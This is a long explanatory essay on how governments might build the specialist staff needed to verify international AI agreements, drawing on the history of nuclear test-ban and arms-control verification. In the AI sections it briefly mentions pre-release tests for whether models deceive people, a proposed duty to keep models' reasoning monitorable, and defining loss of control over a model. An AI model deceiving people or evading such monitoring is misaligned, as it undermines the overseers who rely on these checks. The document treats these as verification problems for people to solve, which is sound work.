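# Building and keeping the government expertise needed to verify AI agreements

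## What does verifying an agreement demand of a government's specialists?

Verification is the process of judging whether a party keeps an agreement, from gathering evidence to deciding what it shows. Governments have applied it to nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Researchers in several countries now want governments to apply it to artificial intelligence, under agreements that might cap the largest training runs or require tests before a company releases a powerful model. A government has little reason to rely on a rival's promise unless it can check. Checking requires specialists as well as satellites and legal rights, and these specialists have proved hard to train and keep.

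The vocabulary comes from arms control, where monitoring is the part of verification that collects and analyses evidence. It does not include the political judgement on compliance. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, monitors kept continuous watch at the perimeter of plants that built intercontinental missiles. They could report what left a plant, but only the two governments could decide whether anything unexpected was a breach.

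Unresolved doubts about compliance can end a treaty. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of cheating and their joint commission failed to settle the dispute. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) concludes that states should take such doubts to the commission early and in private, because public accusations tend to make positions harder to change.

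National technical means are a state's own methods of monitoring another state remotely, such as satellites, seismometers and signals collection. They were the only means of verifying the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which at first allowed each side two missile-defence sites. Installations of that size are hard to hide from satellites. In an on-site inspection, foreign or international inspectors visit a place to check compliance directly. The INF Treaty relied heavily on such inspections, both at missile bases and at the places where each side destroyed its missiles.

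Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn through practice and personal contact, and that written records do not fully convey. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, is an inspectorate, a standing body that employs, trains and sends out inspectors. Since the 1960s, its staff have fixed seals to valves and containers at nuclear sites so that nobody can open them unnoticed. A manual can explain how to attach a seal, but learning to spot one that somebody has opened and closed again takes practice with a great many seals, preferably next to a colleague who has caught a bad one before.

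### Five jobs

Negotiators in the 1980s built the verification system that later treaties adapted. Mayhew and colleagues describe a regular exchange of data as its foundation. Each party declares every item the treaty limits and keeps it in the accounts until it is destroyed or converted. The other party checks a selection of those entries by several methods at once. Running such a system takes five kinds of work.

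Specialists have to invent the verification methods. In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to place surplus weapons material under international inspection. Inspectors needed to confirm that a container held weapons-grade plutonium, but a detailed radiation measurement can also reveal how a weapon works. The solution was an information barrier, equipment that takes the full measurement out of sight and shows the inspector only whether the object passes. Designing one takes a physicist who knows what the detector can pick up and a weapons specialist who knows which features of the reading are secret. The designers also need to be suspicious, because the host must be sure that the equipment does not leak secrets and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged it. The project ended before the second problem, known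 as authentication, was solved.

Analysing evidence requires different skills. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not entered into force, but much of its worldwide network of seismic, underwater-sound, infrasound and radionuclide stations already operates, and an international centre passes the data on to governments. An analyst looking for a nuclear test in that data has to know what earthquakes and quarry blasts look like. Working out what is missing is harder. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors checked mainly the material and sites that states had declared, and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 showed that a declaration could be correct but incomplete. South Africa gave up its weapons voluntarily and let the agency go anywhere at any time, but the agency still had to reconstruct years of past activity before it could say that nothing was left out.

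Inspectors work from detailed rules. START I's inspection protocol ran to 74 pages, and a team on a short-notice visit had to know from it where they could go and what they could measure. They also had to be able to tell one type of missile from another. Other visits were scheduled, such as those to watch a missile being destroyed, while challenge inspections went to places where no treaty-limited item was supposed to be. On every kind of visit, inspectors need enough technical judgment to notice anything unusual and enough discipline to record it without starting an argument on site.

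Specialists advise negotiators before there is anything to inspect. They have to know what instruments can detect, and what their own country would give up by granting the other side each right of access it seeks for itself. In the test-ban talks of the early 1960s, Washington and Moscow could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. The 1963 treaty therefore left out underground tests, which War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out were the category that needed intrusive checks. The ban's scope depended on what specialists could verify and what politicians would let them verify. Mayhew and colleagues worry that this skill is fading while talks stand still. Their centre in Vienna brought 25 diplomats, officers and officials together for three days, partly to rehearse a negotiation over warheads.

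The fifth job, hosting, gets the least attention. When foreign inspectors arrive, the host government's specialists must let them see what the treaty entitles them to see and nothing more. They usually do this through managed access, which means controlling the route, covering sensitive equipment or restricting instruments. They need to know the site's secrets and the treaty's text equally well, because hiding too much looks like cheating. Britain and Norway practised both hosting and inspecting from 2007 to 2015, as they worked out how a state without nuclear weapons could confirm the dismantling of a warhead without learning how to build one.

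A government without these specialists still receives evidence but cannot assess it. It has the other party's declaration, which is what needs verifying, and perhaps an ally's opinion. The ally may be right, but it gathers much of its information secretly, may be unable to share the raw data, and has its own reasons for wanting a treaty to survive or fail. Many states accept this position in nuclear matters because the IAEA does the checking for them. An agreement between two rivals has no such independent body unless they create one, and without it, a side that cannot interpret the evidence must rely on its rival's word.

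### What an AI agreement might ask governments to check

Proposals for AI agreements differ widely in ambition, but most of the checks they would require of governments concern what a model can do, whether its safeguards hold, where AI chips are, and what developers train on them.

Specialists check what a model can do through AI evaluation, which means testing its capabilities, its behaviour and the strength of its safeguards. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong calls for developers to test models rigorously before release, including for whether they can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive people. These tests raise a problem similar to that of the incomplete declaration. A tester who gets a model to produce working attack code has shown that it can, but one who fails has shown much less, because a better prompt or better tools might have succeeded. Governments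 therefore need staff who can tell a thorough attempt from a feeble one.

Safeguards are measures that keep a capable model from doing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests or screening its output. Some are outside the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine both the product and the developer, including the developer's information security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. The paper also proposes graded assurance levels, so that readers know what an audit can and cannot establish, and lists rapid growth in the number of auditors as one condition for the scheme to work.

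Training a leading model takes very large numbers of AI chips, so verifying an agreement can include compute verification, which means checking claims about how many chips exist, where they are and what they are used for. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and ban some research, with verification at its centre because the parties do not trust each other. An inspector might need to confirm that a training run, the long computation that turns data into a working model, stayed under an agreed size. Some suggested rules also cover how models are designed. A list of possible terms in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* starts with a duty to keep models' step-by-step reasoning in a form that people can monitor. Counting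 chips would not help check this, so an inspector would need to understand how the model works.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still found that many agreements look verifiable without speculative technology. It judged that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years, given serious effort and, for some agreements, heavy investment in new equipment. These findings are encouraging about the methods but don't show where the staff would come from. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), which draws lessons from nuclear and chemical treaties, treats strong technical expertise inside the governing body as necessary because the technology moves so fast.

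The United Nations science brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the European Union, the United States and China have adopted laws or initiatives under which developers report on their own systems, but that these reports do not replace outside checks. Such reports are little more than what arms control calls a declaration, a party's own account of its holdings or activities.

### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

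On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit group, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers on how their countries might check each other. Shih, Song and colleagues draw on lessons from past cooperation to explore the possibilities and limits of joint work on verification, then examine how a broad goal for governing AI can become a concrete claim that somebody can check. They divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based methods, which they call complementary.

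Judging by the labels, oversight-based verification covers testing, auditing and inspection by people. It most closely resembles past arms control verification and needs the most staff.

Proof-based verification would replace the inspector's access with mathematics. Lawfare describes a method in which one party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result, with evidence that it ran the right program on the right data. This serves as an information barrier built from cryptography. A developer could in principle show that a model passed a test without handing over the model. The party receiving the result would still need specialists to judge whether the program measures what the agreement is about and whether the data came from the real system.

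Infrastructure-based verification presumably relies on physical facilities and equipment. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, an agreement could oblige operators to log how the data centres are used, and future chips might certify what they have computed. This approach would require hardware and network engineers, whom arms control agencies have had little reason to employ.

Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. They also want the two sides to develop the tools in a way that both can trust, which proved difficult with the Trilateral Initiative's equipment.

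### Where US-China diplomacy stands

The official talks are at a much earlier stage. They grew out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Beijing at first announced the new dialogue as a formal outcome, but Washington issued no matching statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. A first exchange on AI took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, so economic officials have so far handled the subject.

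At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to establish a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts, which differ in small ways. The White House text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House text also schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text schedules it "in November 2026".

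In a speech on 10 November, reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said that the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, but it is unconfirmed whether the dialogue itself convened. Writing in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) on 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the next round as due that month, and there seem to be no public reports of a session up to early December.

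On the American account, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described the agreement to CNBC on 20 November, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. It widens an understanding that Xi reached with President Biden in Lima in November 2024, that humans, and not AI, would decide on the use of nuclear weapons (GZERO Media, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the new commitment will work. It would be very hard to verify, because satellite images cannot show whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or merely approved it, and few governments would open their command systems to a rival's inspectors.

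None of these arrangements, as published, provides for inspection, and no AI agreement now in force between states appears to give one party's inspectors the right to enter another's laboratories or data centres. Schemes with serious verification remain proposals, but the think tank IFP recommends that Washington use the dialogue to prepare verification measures. It cites a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

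Even the modest incident channel will need specialists. A Chinese commentary on the November agenda, 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposed that the two sides first agree on what counts as a serious loss of control over a model, and then on which incidents to report, how fast and with what information. Specialists on each side would have to apply those definitions quickly to a foreign company's model and decide whether the warning was accurate, mistaken or a bluff. Public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a day before the Shenzhen summit opened.

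## How was a science of verification built after 1958?

The first serious talks on a nuclear test ban created a demand for people who could recognise a hidden underground explosion, which hardly anyone had tried to do by 1958. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes seismology, the study of earthquakes and the waves they send through the Earth, as a small academic subject at that time. It had a few tens of institutions worldwide, and its stations kept paper records that outsiders rarely saw. According to the National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation*, the field depended on a "handful of dedicated workers" with little money.

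An explosion in the atmosphere gives off debris, sound and radio waves that instruments can detect from far away, but a deeply buried one gives off only seismic waves. By the summer of 1958, only one fully contained underground test had taken place. The United States conducted that test, Rainier, in Nevada in September 1957, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT).

### The Conference of Experts

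President Eisenhower wanted scientists to establish how a nuclear test ban could be monitored before diplomats negotiated one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political matter, then gave way. Scientists from the United States, Britain, France and Canada met colleagues from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958.

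Three physicists, James Fisk, Robert Bacher and Ernest Lawrence, made up the American delegation, and about a dozen physicists and seismologists advised them. The State Department sent three fairly junior observers. The Soviet team, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a very senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet government saw the technical talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the American government was still trying to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

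The experts had to decide how many control posts, or monitoring stations, a ban would need. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110, spaced to pick up the sound of atmospheric tests, and thought existing earthquake stations could cover the underground ones. Two American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 posts. William Penney, who led the British, offered a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

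The conference recommended a system based on Penney's plan, and the three nuclear powers opened negotiations on 31 October. The United States had just completed Hardtack II, a series of Nevada tests that included several underground explosions. The Air Force's monitoring service analysed the readings, and a panel of senior seismologists reviewed them. In January 1959 American diplomats told Tsarapkin that the number of earthquakes that might resemble an explosion of a given size was 10 to 15 times higher than the experts had assumed. Penney's network would therefore be reliable only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more.

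Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China alone would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists had learned that the true number was about zero. Richards and Zavales trace the error to several assumptions that all raised the estimate. For example, Romney counted about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, but the later figure was 7,500.

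Soviet and American scientists argued over the new data in Geneva in November and December 1959. Historian Kai-Henrik Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, reconstructs the quarrel from the verbatim records. Each side fitted its own formula linking an explosion's yield in kilotons, Y, to its seismic magnitude, M:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

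The Americans expected a one-kiloton explosion to produce a magnitude of 3.65, and the Soviets expected 4.2. Because small earthquakes vastly outnumber larger ones, this gap of about half a magnitude meant that 25,000 earthquakes a year could hide such a test by the American estimate, but only 3,000 by the Soviet one. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of data. The Americans kept every reading, while the Soviet seismologists left out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the blast, where the Earth's structure weakens the waves.

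Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the American team included both supporters and opponents of a ban. He found no sign in the records that either side argued in bad faith. The scientists had five useful explosions to study, too few to rule out either formula.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

An analyst first works out which signals on different records came from the same event. This is difficult because about ten earthquakes a day worldwide produce waves as large as Rainier's. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 400 kilometres away, then raised the figure to 3,700 based on a record from Alaska. That record contained many other signals of similar size within the same 24 hours.

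The next step is to locate the event, using the differences in when the fastest seismic waves, called P-waves, reach each station. An event far out at sea that makes no sound in the water is almost certainly an earthquake. So is a deep one, because nobody can drill 30 kilometres down to place a bomb. Later work cited by Richards and Zavales found that depth and distance from the coast were enough to identify 90% of events above about magnitude 4.5 as earthquakes.

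Seismic estimates of depth and position can both go wrong in unfamiliar rock. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device, Gnome, in a New Mexico salt dome at a depth of about 350 metres. The seismic estimate of its depth was 130 kilometres, which would have marked it as an earthquake. The estimated position was also so far off that the blast lay outside the 200 square kilometres that a Soviet proposal would have opened to inspectors. Seismologists can correct for local geology, but only with records of events at known positions in the region.

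For shallow events on land, the experts of 1958 relied on first motion. An explosion pushes the rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake the two sides of a fault slide past each other, so at some stations the ground should first move down. But background noise often hides the first movement. Western experts also pointed out that a station's staff could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires, so it mattered a great deal who staffed the control posts. In February 1959 a British minister told Parliament that Britain wanted a considerable proportion of neutral nationals at the posts and that the Soviet proposals would exclude neutrals altogether (Hansard, 1959).

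The method that worked compares the strength of two kinds of seismic wave. Body-wave magnitude (mb) measures P-waves, which travel through the Earth's interior. Surface-wave magnitude (Ms) measures slower waves that spread across the surface. Explosions produce relatively weak surface waves, so an explosion has a much lower Ms than an earthquake with the same mb.

Longshot, an American underground test in the Aleutian Islands, is an unusually clear example. Seismologists would have expected an earthquake with Longshot's mb to have an Ms of about 6.1, but they measured 3.9. Each unit of magnitude stands for a tenfold change in the size of the waves, so the gap of 2.2 units means that Longshot's surface waves were about 1/160 the size of an earthquake's. In a 1971 comparison of explosions and earthquakes in Nevada, the average gap was 0.8 units, a factor of about six, which was still enough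 to tell the two groups apart.

Researchers at Columbia University's Lamont observatory did much of the early work on this method. One of the first large comparisons, covering more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions, came out in June 1963, a few weeks before negotiators gave up on banning underground tests.

### Project Vela

The government funded this research because the 1958 estimates had failed. In March 1959 a White House panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended spending about $18 million a year on better seismology, plus $12 million a year for two years on experimental explosions. American academic seismology had been receiving about $0.7 million a year. The government provided the money, at least for the seismology.

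In September 1959 the Defense Department gave the job to its new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). The programme, Project Vela, included Vela Uniform, which covered underground explosions, and the development of satellites to watch for explosions in space and the atmosphere. Bates (1962), who worked in ARPA's test detection office, called Project Vela the first full national effort to develop a particular arms control technology in *Detection and Identification of Nuclear Explosions Underground (Project VELA UNIFORM)*. ARPA rarely had more than a hundred professional staff for all its programmes, and no American institution had the range of expertise to handle Vela Uniform alone, so the agency spread the work over some forty major contracts with universities, companies and other parts of government.

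The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million, a good part of which went to building and running large groups of instruments. ARPA's yearly seismic budget then fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, while universities continued to receive about $6 million a year until 1983. On those figures, the universities' share rose from about a fifth of the budget to three quarters because ARPA had cut almost everything else.

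Vela's most widely used product was the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, which the US Coast and Geodetic Survey set up in the early 1960s. It grew to about 125 stations, most of them outside the United States, with matching instruments and records in one format. Before the network existed, researchers comparing two stations could seldom be sure whether a difference came from the Earth or the equipment. According to the National Academies, the Survey's successors copied the records onto microfilm, and the network drew in institutions that had never had modern instruments. Its data also helped establish that the Earth's crust is made of moving plates. That discovery was unrelated to arms control, but it made seismology an exciting subject for students to choose.

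The growth in people is harder to measure than the growth in money. The National Research Council's *Responsibilities and Requirements of a Growing Science* (1969) credited Vela Uniform with a major expansion of the field and called the core of seismologists built up in those years "excellent in quality", but did not say how many there were. AIP's oral history *Charles Archambeau* gives some idea of how the training worked. Most of Archambeau's fellow students at the California Institute of Technology could not afford to be there without support. Defense Department contracts paid them as research associates throughout graduate school, and they worked on problems that interested the department and the CIA. Several, including Don Anderson and Nafi Toksöz, later trained students of their own. Archambeau worked from 1962 to 1966 for the contractor that ran Vela Uniform's data centre in Virginia.

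### Experts outside the government

The Air Force's monitoring service, later called the Air Force Technical Applications Center, watched daily for foreign tests. ARPA's first Vela order went to the Air Force, and the service was the main user of the universities' discoveries. The service gave the government a permanent staff with long experience of real signals. But for a few years it had also supplied the evidence in the test-ban debate and the most influential interpretation of it. Romney's estimate had gone to Congress when few people could challenge it.

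The Vela program built a science of verification, largely because so much of its work was open. Earthquakes happen every day and their records were public, so a student could learn seismology without a security clearance. Seismologists were also useful to oil companies, mining firms and engineers designing for earthquakes, so most could earn a living between negotiations without the government having to employ them, and they were still available when a new dispute arose.

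Lynn Sykes of Lamont-Doherty Earth Observatory, for example, began with natural earthquakes and drifted into test monitoring, as the observatory's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts* recounts, and testified at five or more congressional hearings, many of them in the 1980s. By then the United States and the Soviet Union were observing a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests, and the US government had doubts about Soviet compliance.

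Geology contributed a lot to those doubts. Seismic waves from the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, lose less strength as they travel out than waves from Nevada. A 150-kiloton explosion at the Soviet site registers a magnitude of about 6.1, according to a formula published for the site in 1992. Applying a formula published for Nevada in 1981 to that magnitude would give roughly 470 kilotons, making a lawful test appear to be about three times the limit. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, argue that the talks of 1982 to 1990 on verifying the limit showed how people can misuse technical arguments for political ends. The talks still produced new procedures, with help from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each side measured an explosion at the other's test site.

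Independent experts can correct an official estimate, but they cannot make officials accept the correction. In a February 2026 lecture at Princeton University (2026), Richards was still discussing what happens when policymakers reject a conclusion that the technical community firmly holds.

The reserve of academics also depended on steady funding. In 1990 Congress took funds from ARPA to set up a separate Air Force programme for university research, which paid out about $3.3 million a year from 1993 to 1996. Its budget was in doubt every year, and the National Research Council found that many leading seismologists chose to stay away.

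Some people working on AI verification now want a programme like Project Vela. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a July 2026 appeal by Amodo, names Vela as an inspiration. Amodo builds verification hardware and would benefit from such a programme. The comparison with Vela is reasonable for funding but weaker for training experts, because AI companies own the records of their training runs and students cannot practise on them as seismologists practised on earthquakes.

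### How many inspections a year?

Even a good network would leave some events unexplained, and the West wanted inspectors to visit the sites. The Soviet government saw this as a cover for spying. The two sides bargained over inspection for five years.

| Date | United States and Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | Every suspicious event | Case by case, with a veto |
| February–March 1960 | About 20 a year on Soviet territory | No quota |
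| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| Early 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The last row follows Daley (2026), *Proving the Negative*. Richards and Zavales give the same two numbers for a related dispute in January 1963 over how many sealed automatic stations the Soviet Union would accept.

Daley argues that both figures expressed political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from the science. The record mostly supports this. The American figure of 20 began as a decision to inspect 30% of unidentified events, which the drafters thought would be enough to deter cheating. Seismologists could estimate the number of events, but not what share had to be inspected to deter the Soviet Union. The Soviet figure was no more technical, and Moscow had said openly in 1959 that political considerations should determine the number.

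The research did affect the bargaining. In 1962 better records cut the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, and Vela's data indicated that only 10 to 15 events of that size would remain unidentified. Washington lowered its demand soon afterwards. Its earlier reasoning would have allowed a still lower number, since 30% of 10 to 15 is between three and five, close to the Soviet offer. But by then American negotiators had dropped the 4.75 threshold and were seeking a ban on all tests, so smaller and more doubtful events also counted.

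Evasion was also a concern. In 1959, Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation had calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The Berkner panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely. In March 1963, Romney was still citing a factor of 200. The government's project to build a test cavity had run into delays by then, and by 1965 it had spent more than its $3.2 million estimate without starting construction. The physics was sound, but a senator could conclude from it either that cheating was possible or that it was absurdly difficult.

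So politics set the number, within limits that research could narrow, but the number was not the only obstacle to a comprehensive ban. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved one even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on a figure. American negotiators took one seismologist, Frank Press, to Moscow in July 1963 and asked for meetings with Soviet colleagues. Their hosts replied that all of them were out of town or otherwise unavailable. Within days the delegations had turned to a treaty that did not ban underground testing.

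By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor a test ban to the standard Washington had wanted in 1963, without any of the 170 control posts. More than 1,500 underground tests took place in the three decades after the early talks failed, about one a week.

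## Why did national laboratories hold so much of the expertise?

The people who prepared the American share of those tests became the US government's largest group of verification specialists. Two national laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, designed every American nuclear weapon. A third, Sandia, engineered the parts around the nuclear core, such as firing systems and locks. University seismologists could study the waves from an explosion, but laboratory staff also knew what had exploded, at what depth and in what rock.

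The national laboratories took up verification work early. Los Alamos and Sandia built the detectors for Project Vela's satellites. By 1983 Livermore had a head of treaty verification, Milo Nordyke, who estimated how well an underground cavity could muffle a nuclear test. DeWitt, a Livermore physicist who wanted a complete test ban, discussed Nordyke's figures in a *Physics Today* debate on whether the country still needed to test at all (DeWitt 1983).

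### Careers outside the civil service

The government owned the three laboratories but did not employ their scientists. The University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore under contract, and a subsidiary of the telephone company AT&T ran Sandia. These contractors set their own hiring rules and pay scales, so they could pay physicists more than the civil service allowed, though not always as much as industry did. Harold Agnew, who directed Los Alamos from 1970 to 1979, said in Mulkin's interview *The View from San Diego* that pay was one of his reasons for leaving to run a reactor company.

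After Agnew left Los Alamos for a company, he noticed how much freedom he had lost. At the laboratory he could take money from one project to start another, and move people just as easily. A company had to budget in advance and kept only a small reserve. He had this freedom because officials in Washington tolerated it, and he saw it shrink before he left. While it lasted, a laboratory could work on a measuring technique for years before any negotiator asked for one.

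Careers at the laboratories were long. Norris Bradbury directed Los Alamos for 25 years, and J. Carson Mark led its Theoretical Division for 26. Agnew arrived in 1943 as a junior physicist and, apart from his doctoral studies, stayed until he retired. He told Mulkin that he had therefore known whom to believe and which brilliant colleagues sometimes got things wrong, whereas at his new company he had to learn this. An agency that assembles a new group of experts for each negotiation lacks this tacit knowledge about people.

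Only people with a special security clearance can see warhead design data, and the background checks take months. Laboratory scientists already had the clearance for their ordinary work, so the government could send them to a negotiation at short notice.

Weapons work also paid their salaries when there was no negotiation. Livermore had more than 7,000 employees in 1983 and a proposed budget of $584 million for the following year. A physicist who came home from failed talks went back to preparing the next test. The United States carried out about 220 underground explosions between 1976 and 1990, more than one a month, and each gave the crews practice in placing instruments and working out a yield. Los Alamos could also employ people on energy research, which made up about half its work by 1978. Robert Thorn, who led its weapons programme, told the Federation of American Scientists (1978),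 a group that favoured a test ban, that the energy research helped him attract people who worked on both energy and weapons.

Verification expertise was a by-product of weapons work. The weapons budget already paid for the specialists, so the government seldom had to decide how many it wanted for verification. But it also had no separate way to keep them when nuclear testing stopped in 1992. A government that housed AI testing in these laboratories would likewise seldom have to decide how many specialists it wanted, but it would depend on another mission to keep them.

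### What a weapons designer can see

Inspectors counting warheads under a treaty have to consider that some may be fake. Someone who has designed a warhead knows what radiation its plutonium gives off, how much of it the surrounding materials absorb, and which features would be hard to imitate. *Supporting the President's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Agenda* (Doyle and Meek, 2009), written at Los Alamos, said that nobody had yet solved the problem of confirming that an object removed from a missile really is a warhead. Researchers had built prototypes, but nobody had produced a reliable system that both sides would accept.

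Prototypes need testing on real warhead parts and weapons material, which only a few guarded sites have. Both sides also need their own weapons specialists. Doyle and Meek want the two sides to develop the equipment together, so that the host knows it leaks no secrets and the inspector can trust its readings. Hiring excellent detector physicists would not be enough for a country to give either assurance.

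Much verification requires none of this knowledge. An analyst can count missile silos in a satellite photograph, or tell an explosion from an earthquake, without knowing how a bomb works. Measuring the size of an explosion requires some, and American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked together on this problem.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. Van Der Vink and Paine report that the US arms control agency had recommended 75 and President Nixon offered 100 in Moscow, but Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Both governments kept to the limit from 1976, although the US Senate had not approved the treaty.

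American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves. Officials described the method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. In 1987 a Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. Van Der Vink and Paine object that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and was just as likely to be measured above 600. A government planning to cheat therefore could not count on the error making its test look smaller.

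Analysts could also reduce the uncertainty below a factor of two by combining estimates from different kinds of seismic wave. If each of Z independent methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined estimate has a factor of K raised to the power 1/√Z. If each method has a factor of two, combining two methods reduces the factor to 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5.

The geology of Kazakhstan also made Soviet tests look larger than they were. The US Air Force's scientific panel accepted in 1977 that its estimates needed correcting for this, but it recommended a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to be sure of not underestimating any Soviet test. Some tests near the limit then looked like breaches, and from 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

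President Reagan asked for new verification terms based on CORRTEX, a technique from Los Alamos. A crew drills a second hole about ten metres from the one that holds the bomb and lowers an electrical cable into the second hole. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable, and a recorder at the surface measures how fast the cable shortens over a few thousandths of a second. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so analysts can work out the yield if they know the rock's properties.

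The method sounds more direct than seismology, but it also infers the yield from movement in the ground. Van Der Vink and Paine list several ways to get it wrong:

- At a depth of some 700 metres, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable shifts an estimate near 150 kilotons by about 50.
- A bomb placed at one end of its container, rather than the middle, can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four.
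- The result depends on which milliseconds of the recording the analyst uses. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, one choice gave an average of 110 kilotons and a narrower one gave 60.

Choosing the right part of the recording took experience of earlier tests in similar rock, so the laboratories' staff were hard to replace. The Piledriver comparison slightly overstates the value of that experience, because everyone already knew the answer. In August 1986 the Reagan administration predicted, from four trials in Nevada, that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites. The prediction applied only to explosions above 50 kilotons in types of rock the Americans knew, and officials often left out this condition in public.

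The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts that senior scientists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. They proposed to settle the argument by measuring one explosion at each side's test site. The two foreign ministers signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1988. C. Paul Robinson, a former head of weapons work at Los Alamos who became the chief American negotiator, remembered a document nearly three inches thick, according to PONARS Eurasia's *U.S.-Russia Nuclear Lab-to-Lab Cooperation*.

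The first explosion, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, with several dozen Soviet scientists present. Viktor Mikhailov led their technical delegation, which included members of both Soviet weapons design institutes, Nikolai Voloshin of VNIITF and Ryurik Trunin of VNIIEF. The American team then flew to the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan for the second explosion, on 14 September.

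Press reports put the CORRTEX readings for Kearsarge at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit of 150. The Soviet news agency TASS gave the Soviet seismic estimate as 140 and pointed out that the preferred American method had registered an American violation. Robinson said that the yield was clearly below 150. The CORRTEX figures were 11 to 16% higher than the Soviet estimate, well within the 30% error that Washington claimed for the method, so the two measurements were consistent.

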